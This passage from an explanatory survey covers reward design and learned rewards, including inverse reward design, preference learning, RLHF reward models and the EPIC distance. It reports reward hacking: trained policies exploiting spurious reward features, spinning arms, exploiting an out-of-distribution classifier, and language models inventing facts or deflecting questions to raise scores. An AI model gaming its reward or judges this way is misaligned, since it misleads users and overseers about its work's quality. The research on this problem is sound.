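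Ratner and colleagues tested this on participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the first study, 30 participants designed rewards for five grid maps, each containing only some of the possible terrains. They saw the route that a hidden true reward produced and moved sliders until their own reward produced the same route. In the second study, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. All participants tried both independent and joint design, and the researchers measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated environments.

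Independent design took 51.4% less time than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret, averaged over the two tasks. In the grid study, participants gave independent design an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, and joint design 2.35.

Some of the difference in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid study, but independent design still did significantly better on both tasks. Practice doesn't explain the result either. Participants in the grid study always did independent design first, so any benefit from practice would have gone to joint design. The arm study varied the order.

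### When dividing the work helps less

Three further grid studies, with 80 participants each, varied the maps. Independent design's advantage shrank to an average of 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, the designer has to weigh them all against each other each time, as in joint design, and with only two, the trade-offs are easy under either method. Independent design led to lower regret across sets of three to nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five.

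When many different rewards produce the desired route on a map, a designer quickly finds one, but it may be far from the true reward. Maps where few rewards work are harder to design for and give more information about the true reward. Regret was lower overall on these harder maps, but the benefit of independent design there was small and not statistically significant.

### Choosing between candidate rewards

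Even if the designer writes a separate reward for every environment, she reveals only which behaviour she thinks is best in each. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues also ask her to compare behaviours that are not the best. Their example is a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. To fill in the details, suppose she can choose between a $6 overnight flight with a stop, a $7 nonstop overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight with a stop.

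Alice writes a proxy of −1 per dollar and −5 per stop. The program picks the $7 flight, which is the right choice, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. IRD can't detect the omission, because the $7 flight is best whether or not she minds flying overnight.

A query gives Alice a short list Q of candidate rewards and asks which one the program should use. Candidate A is −1 per dollar and nothing else, so it buys the $6 flight. Candidate B adds −10 for an overnight flight, so it buys the $8 flight. Neither buys the flight she wants, but her answer shows how she ranks the other two. The probability that she picks candidate v is

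P(v | w, Q) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(v′))

where φ(v) describes the behaviour that v produces and the sum runs over the candidates in Q. This sum is much cheaper to compute than the one in IRD, which covers every proxy Alice could have written.

Suppose Alice's preferences about prices and stops are known, and the program assigns equal probabilities to an overnight flight bothering her as much as a $3 higher price and to it not bothering her at all. With β = 2, the query works out as follows.

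| Cost to Alice of flying overnight | True value of A's flight | True value of B's flight | Chance she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | −14 | −13 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | −11 | −13 | 0.02 |

If Alice picks B, the probability that she minds overnight flights rises from 50% to 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018) = 98%. If she picks A, it falls to 11%.

The program has to choose its query before it hears the answer, so it computes how much information the answer should give on average:

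I(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The program assigns a probability of 0.45 to Alice picking B, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. Some of that uncertainty is noise that would remain even if her true weights were known. The noise is 0.53 bits in the first row of the table and 0.13 in the second, or 0.33 on average. The query is therefore expected to provide about 0.66 bits of information about her weights.

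### Why no answer settles the lava weight

A query on a map without lava might offer two rewards that differ only in their lava weights, −100 and +100. Both send the robot along the same route, so under the model Alice answers at random, whatever she thinks of lava. Her answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, but all of it is noise, so the query is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Candidates that also differ on grass may produce different routes, but neither route crosses lava, so the designer's choice between them provides no more evidence about lava than a single proxy did in Lavaland. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose choosing the environments as well. A real designer who saw "lava: +100" on the screen might object immediately, but the model cannot use her objection.

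The experiments used simulated designers and one training environment at a time. One task had 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a grid with 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid. The 100 test environments had the same features in new arrangements. Large queries did better at first, but small queries, even when chosen at random, led to lower test regret than full IRD after as few as five questions. Selecting queries by their expected information did substantially better than selecting them at random.

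In another version, the designer sets one or a few weights while the program fixes the rest, and this also worked well. But when the true reward included interactions between features and the inference assumed a simple weighted sum, the program's uncertainty fell while its test regret stayed high. The simulated designers also answered using the same formula and the same β that the inference assumed. Real people may find it harder to choose between two bad rewards.

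### Searching for environments where the reward fails

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward, the robot updates its beliefs as in IRD, and the robot then proposes the environment where her next reward should be most informative.

This could settle the lava weight. In the previous section's map, a short route crosses lava and a detour avoids it. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and β = 2, a designer choosing between the two routes would pick the detour 73% of the time when the weight is −1 and 5% of the time when it is +1. Her choice would give about 0.41 bits of information about the weight, compared with 0 on a map without lava. A robot uncertain only about lava would therefore propose this map, but only if the environments it searches include lava. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the development environments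 cover everything the robot will meet after deployment.

They tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, it led to lower regret in deployment environments than proposing environments at random or choosing those with the most traffic. Crowding was a poor predictor of where a reward would fail. In one proposed scene, the road was fairly empty, but the current reward made the car crash.

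The human study involved 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, who designed rewards for the driving they personally preferred. This left no true reward to score against, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as speeding, colliding or leaving the road. Rewards designed with their method caused the fewest violations in the deployment environments. However, in some of the proposed scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules, though in several it only narrowly avoided a collision. The experts could therefore reject driving with a low violation count.

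### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

A designer can't give the right weight to something the robot has no feature for. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, but none of the robot's features measures distance from it. The robot checks how well its existing features explain the push, and if they explain it poorly, asks the person to teach it a new feature.

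The person does this with feature traces. She places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The robot assumes that the feature decreases, at least roughly, along the trace, so every pair of positions becomes a training example. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs, and the robot then uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

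Bobu and colleagues compared this with maximum-entropy IRL, which learned the reward from full demonstrations. They scored the rewards on 10,000 positions sampled from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from the training data. With traces from an expert user, the new method's rewards were closer to the true reward at every amount of data they tried. They also led to better planned motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Demonstrations have to convey both what matters and how much, and they mostly cover good states, while traces also cover bad ones, such as the space directly above the laptop.

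Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those from IRL, even though IRL had expert demonstrations on the physical robot. But experts supplied the pushes that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which features to teach. The researchers also had to limit the network's input to either positions or orientations, because training on both made it learn accidental correlations. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people teach all the features first and then demonstrate the whole task.

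### Comparisons in imagined environments

CRED, a newer method, has people choose between two robot routes and also designs the environment for the comparison. It draws several candidate rewards from its current probability distribution over rewards, plans the best route for each, and looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would reveal the most about the person's preferences. An outer search changes the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel, to make this comparison as informative as possible. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an early version of the paper, reports that the learned rewards also did better than those of earlier methods in separate test environments.

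*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) added a study with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task under each method. They were told what to prefer, such as routes that avoid asphalt. On street navigation, CRED's median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. On a tabletop task it was 0.97, but the difference from the better alternative, at 0.75, was not statistically significant. The human study did not score policies in new environments, so only the earlier evaluation is evidence that the rewards transfer.

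Language models now write reward functions too, but good scores in the environment a reward was written for are weak evidence that it will transfer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two raters, who also wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. The rating exercise was small, but it shows that a benchmark's "true" reward can fail to capture what people want.

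### What the participants had to decide

| Study | Participants | Their task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratner and colleagues, grid | 30 | match a route on screen | regret on 100 new maps |
| Ratner and colleagues, robot arm | 60 | match a motion on screen | regret in 100 new environments |
| He and Dragan | 14 | design rewards for driving they liked | rule violations in deployment environments |
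| Bobu and colleagues | 12 | teach three named features | error on 10,000 positions |
| Tung and colleagues | 25 | compare routes under a stated preference | correlation with the true reward |

People make mistakes that simulated designers do not, and these studies show that the methods can tolerate at least some of those mistakes. The studies also measure effort, which a simulation can't. But in every study except He and Dragan's, the researchers told participants what goals to have. This let them score the result against a true reward, but it removed a large part of a designer's job, which is to work out what matters and notice what is missing.

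Some evidence suggests that designers' mistakes are systematic. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically judged each step on its own, although an agent maximises the total. For example, a designer might give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The order is sensible, but a robot that circles on dirt for eleven steps earns 1.1, more than it would get for reaching the target. The IRD model doesn't allow for systematic errors like this.

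Small samples can also miss serious mistakes that few people make. If one designer in twenty makes a particular mistake, a group of 14 has a 49% chance of including nobody who makes it. Simple tasks with a few ready-made sliders don't show whether designers would think of the relevant factors themselves, because participants can read those factors off the slider labels.

None of these human studies tested a hazard that was absent from training. A direct test would have people write rewards for Lavaland's map of dirt and grass, without mentioning lava, and then run the resulting robots on the map that contains lava.

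## Rewards learned from preferences, including language models

Many people can tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even if they could not demonstrate the task or write a reward function for it. Preference learning infers a reward from these judgments. Developers use it for robots and, on a much larger scale, for language models. The learned reward often predicts new judgments very well, yet a policy trained on it can fail even when the dynamics stay the same.

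### From comparisons to a reward

The usual model of these choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For two attempts A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B), the Bradley-Terry model says

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If a candidate reward gives attempt A a total of 1 and attempt B a total of 3, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is e³ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.88. If the person did prefer B, this candidate fits the choice better than one that gives both attempts the same total, for which the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the reward, usually a neural network, to make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible.

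As with a Boltzmann-rational expert, the modeled preferences depend only on the difference between the two total rewards. So when people compare two answers to the same question, their choices can't reveal any part of the reward that depends only on the question. This gap is harmless because the policy chooses only the answer.

### Features that accompany success

A comparison shows which attempt was better but not why. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. In simplified form, let x be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward is −|x|. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every recorded attempt, a learned reward of −x gives the same totals, so it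 fits every comparison equally well. But at x = −20, behind the head, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. A policy trained on the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and continues behind the head.

A feature unrelated to the task can also receive weight. Suppose that in each comparison, the better attempt is one unit higher in both closeness to a target and joint speed. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights, as in Lavaland's two-sensor test. Let the sum be 2, and suppose that training puts 1.9 on closeness and 0.1 on speed. An attempt that reaches the target with a closeness of 1 and a speed of 1 scores 2. An arm with a closeness of 0 scores more if it spins at a speed above 20. The weight on speed is small, but speed has a much wider range than closeness, and none of the recorded attempts came near 20.

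Training a policy exposes either error, because the training algorithm searches for whatever the learned reward scores highly, including states that nobody compared. More comparisons of the same kind would not expose these errors. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for this reliance on features that accompany success without causing it. The CoinRun agents went wrong in a similar way, although their reward was correct.

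### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues ran a retraining test with unchanged dynamics. They replaced a share of an expert policy's actions, ranging from none to all, with random ones and recorded the resulting behavior. They used the true reward to label every comparison, so the labels contained no human error. They then froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

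| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, the learned reward encouraged moving the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the itch-scratching task, the arm flailed near the itch.

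To check whether the optimiser was to blame, Tien and colleagues scored both policies by the learned reward, as suggested in the first section. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 by that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The training algorithm had optimised the learned reward successfully, so the fault was in the reward. The other two tasks led to the same conclusion.

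On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the check instead showed that the optimiser had failed. With the largest set of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. The second policy also scored higher on the learned reward, at 816 against 191, so the optimiser had missed a policy that was better by the reward it was maximising. Tien and colleagues think this task is easier for reward learning because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network received directly as an input.

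### What more data and better inputs change

More comparisons raised held-out accuracy on every task in the next table, but their effect on the true return was uneven.

| Task | True return, 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | −153.0 | −45.4 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | −56.6 | −68.0 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
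| Lunar lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 178.6 |

Feeding improved steadily, and its success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. Reacher's return was worst with the most data, although its success rate rose from 4% to 10%. Reacher's true reward also penalises large torques, which may be why fast spinning lowered the return so much.

The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The largest set contains every possible pair from just 324 recorded attempts, and the smallest comes from 40. Every attempt is an expert's behaviour with random actions mixed in, so deliberate spinning is unlikely to appear no matter how many pairs the researchers form.

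Changing the reward network's inputs sometimes helped more. In Reacher, removing features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, improved the policy drastically. Removing such features didn't help in feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. In itch scratching, the inputs were enough to determine whether a scratch had occurred, but the network never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a ready-made "scratched" feature. This fits the results on feature traces in the previous section, where people taught the robot a missing feature directly.

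Hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the reward network cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. With the food hidden, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The main experiment had a success rate of 60.3% on the same task, also with the food visible, so results on feeding are sensitive to details of the set-up.

Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance. Some simulated users sometimes chose the worse of two attempts, and others skipped pairs in which both were bad. Rewards learned from their labels were at least as accurate on test comparisons as rewards learned from perfect labels, but the resulting policies did far worse.

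Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour did not fix the problem in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues. They sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, added the comparisons to the data, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. Test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They also trained a classifier beforehand to recognise the region the comparisons covered, and used it to penalise the policy for leaving that region. The policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier as well, and the results got worse.

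### States and dynamics in a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same two steps to language models. A reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model, which is the policy, to produce answers that score higher.

In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text. For a single answer, almost nothing about these dynamics could change, so a reward model is mostly tested on states that its training data never contained.

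Changed dynamics seem to become a concern again when other people or programs respond to a language model, though this is an inference, not a finding of the studies below. If a search tool starts returning errors, the same query leads to a different next state. A reward model that had learned to credit searching because searches used to lead to good answers would then still credit it, much like the learned reward that gives a bonus for a bridge that later jams.

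A learned reward may face unfamiliar states because users ask things that nobody asked when the comparisons were collected, or because the policy gives answers unlike those that people compared. The mismatch in answers grows during training even if the prompts never change. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the two sources mathematically.

### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

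Most tests of these shifts measure how often a reward model picks the better of two existing answers, without training a policy on that model.

In an early example, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that judged summaries of English texts. They made the material unfamiliar by machine-translating it into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. The reward model was also more overconfident on translated answers. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and translation is only a rough stand-in for a different author. Still, unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, which is relevant because policy training produces unfamiliar answers.

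*Generalization Analogies* (2023), also from an earlier generation of models, built 69 shifts between training and test data. Reward models performed remarkably well on the most extreme changes of subject. They did worse on shifts designed to reveal whether they had learned a specific wrong lesson, and even the better methods stayed close to chance or below it on 6 of these 15 shifts. One such test offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly. The paper attributes both results partly to the reward models' preference for text that a language model can easily predict, as good answers often are.

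The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites losses of up to 7% in accuracy when rewards derived from a policy trained directly on comparisons are used to score another model's answers. It reports smaller losses for separate reward models.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a model that predicts whether a language-model agent's sequence of actions succeeded. It measures the probability that this predictor scores a random success above a random failure. For agents built on a language model absent from the training data, the probability averaged 0.795 when the data came from one other language model and 0.835 when it came from two. It was about 0.86 for language models included in the training data. All the language models attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from the variety of their behaviour. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, the predictor did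 no better than an untrained network, regardless of how many language models had supplied data.

### How the policy leaves the data behind

A reward model can be right about nearly every answer a language model currently gives and still train it badly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the reward model's scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the worst answer the highest score.

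RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation of the score. Best-of-N sampling, another way to use a reward model, leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

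| Policy | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Best of 16 samples | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Trained with λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As the average score goes up, true quality rises and then falls. It rises at first because mild optimisation mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, and the reward model is right about those two. It falls once optimisation is strong enough to favour the answer that the reward model gets wrong.

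Real training runs can follow this curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from medical rubrics (checklists for grading answers) rather than on a reward learned from preferences. On test questions unlike those in training, an independent "gold" score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

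A reward model can be imperfect without making the policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks all answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour behaviour the policy can produce more of.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the reward kept tracking accuracy as the policy trained. The reward was a language model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers sampled during training against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to produce any type of answer that the judge systematically overrated. But the policy was a small model, the questions had definite answers, and the run lasted only 100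 steps. The medical run was still improving at step 100, though steps in different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

Developers often pick a reward model from a leaderboard of static accuracy. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% are questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had used. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

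They then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness. For best-of-16 sampling, they used 113 reward models to score answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on other tasks was 0.87. They also trained the same model on 17 of the reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

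| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

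(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Above a score of about 50, it is little help in predicting how well a policy will perform after PPO. Nine reward models whose benchmark scores spanned 19 points produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other. The three with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Among the 14 reward models that score above 49, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO result, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.7. That figure depends heavily on the sample, which includes several strong reward models that suit Tulu badly.

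Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct are fine-tuned from the same base model, so the mismatch is subtler than it sounds. The Llama-based reward models were also the best at choosing among Tulu's own answers in the best-of-16 test, so the problem must arise once training begins, perhaps because the policy's answers change or because of some technical interaction with PPO. Malik and colleagues lowered the penalty on moving away from the original model, and the gap remained. They also report the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide a late decline like the one on medical questions.

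On 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its family, higher than other reward models did. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias at about 0.1 standard deviations and found that it stayed fixed during training. A policy related to the reward model starts with a small advantage but doesn't become better at exploiting the reward model.

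Other training experiments also suggest that leaderboards are a weak guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better policies. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

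### Equal accuracy, different policies

Some reward models write out a rationale before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The two reward models' accuracies on three benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

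The rationales suggest why. When someone writes that a presentation went terribly, a reward model may correctly choose a kind answer over a clinical one but justify the choice by the kind answer's bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Bullet points are similar to joint speed in Reacher because they accompany good answers in the comparisons and a policy can easily add more of them.

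Lai and colleagues therefore count a judgment as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. Across their trained policies, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results after training, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of the gap comes from one collapsed run, RRM-32B, although a developer would want a benchmark to predict such a collapse. Without that run, the six policies whose scores the paper lists give correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.8 for plain accuracy. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and graded the matches, so the score also depends on that model's judgment.

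In one of their comparisons without RRM-32B, training Qwen3-8B as a reward model to choose correctly, with no check on its reasons, raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with it then averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 obtained with Qwen3-8B before this training.

Wang and colleagues also matched their reward models for accuracy, and the resulting policies failed in different ways. One reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of probes, policies trained on it invented facts about things that don't exist. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not correspond to a gain in quality, as measured by two further reward models used as a proxy for true quality. Those two models could also misjudge quality, but reliably inventing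 facts is a failure regardless of how they score it.

Plain accuracy misses such differences because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even help training, and proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predict results after RLHF better than plain accuracy does, but their correlation with those results can still be weak.

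A static benchmark also uses answers from other models, whereas the policy will be trained on its own answers. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends that a team planning to replace a reward model sample about 16 answers per prompt from its current policy and score them with both the old and new reward models. The team can then see whether the new model tends to score longer answers, heavier formatting or refusals higher than the old one did. This takes one round of scoring and no training, but it describes only the current policy. The paper advises repeating the comparison at a later checkpoint, because some changes to a reward model move the policy further from its starting point than others, and a 30-step trial run ranked those changes wrongly.

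## Judging a reward without retraining a policy

The result of a retraining test depends on the training algorithm and the environments tried, and the test is also slow. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training three policies on each of five rewards would take about four hours on a toy task in which a point moves along a line. A quick version of their method, which compares reward functions directly, took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons among the same five rewards.

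### Why a small average error is not enough

The average difference between the true and learned rewards over recorded steps is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to the behaviour the learned reward will produce. A learned reward that is 1,000 times the true one can differ from it by a large amount and still lead to the same policy. A small difference can also change the policy. If the true reward is 0.01 for one action and 0 for another, a learned reward of −0.01 for the first and 0 for the second is never off by more than 0.02, yet it leads to the opposite choice.

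Rare actions cause a worse problem. Suppose a robot chooses once between two buttons, and the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The recordings come from someone who pressed A 99.9% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 for A and 10 for B. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. A policy trained on it presses B every time, so its suboptimality is 1, the maximum for this task. More recordings of the same person would not change the average error.

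*STARC* notes that optimising a reward moves the policy away from the data used to check that reward. In the button example, the learned reward can favour B only if its errors on the two buttons add up to at least 1. Those errors raise the average least when they fall entirely on B, which makes up 0.001 of the data, and even then the average is at least 0.001. An average error below 0.001 would therefore have guaranteed the right choice. If the person had never pressed B, even an average error of zero would not have guaranteed it.

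### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The distance is zero between rewards that differ only by potential shaping or a positive scale factor, since neither changes the optimal policy under any dynamics.

1. Remove the shaping from each reward by subtracting averages, which gives its canonical form.
2. Choose a sample of steps, the coverage distribution, and compute both canonical rewards on it.
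3. Take the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers, which ignores their scale, and convert it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards agree up to scale, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently of each other. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it has lowered the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels it. The term for s′ does the same job for the potential at the other end of the step.

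A small example has two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 for ending a step in Y. A shaped version adds a shaping term based on a potential of 10 in Y and 0 in X. A one-way reward gives 1 for crossing from X to Y and nothing for staying in Y.

| Step | True | Shaped | One-way | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | One-way, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
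| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

Under the shaped reward, a step out of X earns 5 on average, a step out of Y earns −5, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value for going from X to Y is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, the same as for the true reward. With all four steps weighted equally, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward. The one-way reward has a correlation of about 0.10 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.67. Without canonicalization, the harmless shaped reward would have looked almost as bad as the harmful one-way reward, with distances of 0.38 and 0.46 respectively.

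The one-way reward has the same flaw as the bicycle bonus. An agent trained on it shuttles between X and Y and earns a true return of 5.3 from X instead of 10. But if Y had no exit, the agent would go to Y and stay there under either reward, so a retraining test would not reveal the flaw. The EPIC distance would still be 0.67, as long as the sample includes the step out of Y.

Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a 3 × 3 grid. Two of their rewards lead to the same path when every move succeeds. When the agent may slip, the best path under one of them is a longer one that keeps clear of a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although retraining without slipping could suggest that they are equivalent.

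### What the distance guarantees

A distance is useful only if a small value implies a small loss. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for finite environments,

suboptimality ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K describes how well the sample covers the steps that matter. At any moment, neither the best policy for the true reward nor the best policy for the learned reward may take a step more than K times as often as the sample contains it. In the two-state example K is 4. In the button example it would be 1,000, because the trained policy always presses a button that makes up a thousandth of the data.

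The bound implies that suboptimality goes to zero as the distance does, and it holds under any dynamics for which K is finite. But it is very loose. For the one-way reward it is at least 300, although no policy in that environment can earn more than 10. So at the distances real learned rewards have, the case for EPIC depends on how well it predicts the results of retraining in experiments.

### Distances and returns in the maze

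Gleave and colleagues ran that comparison in the maze with a wall, using steps sampled only from the training version. They sampled from a policy that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained nine policies on each reward in the training maze and nine in the altered one.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, altered maze |
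|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
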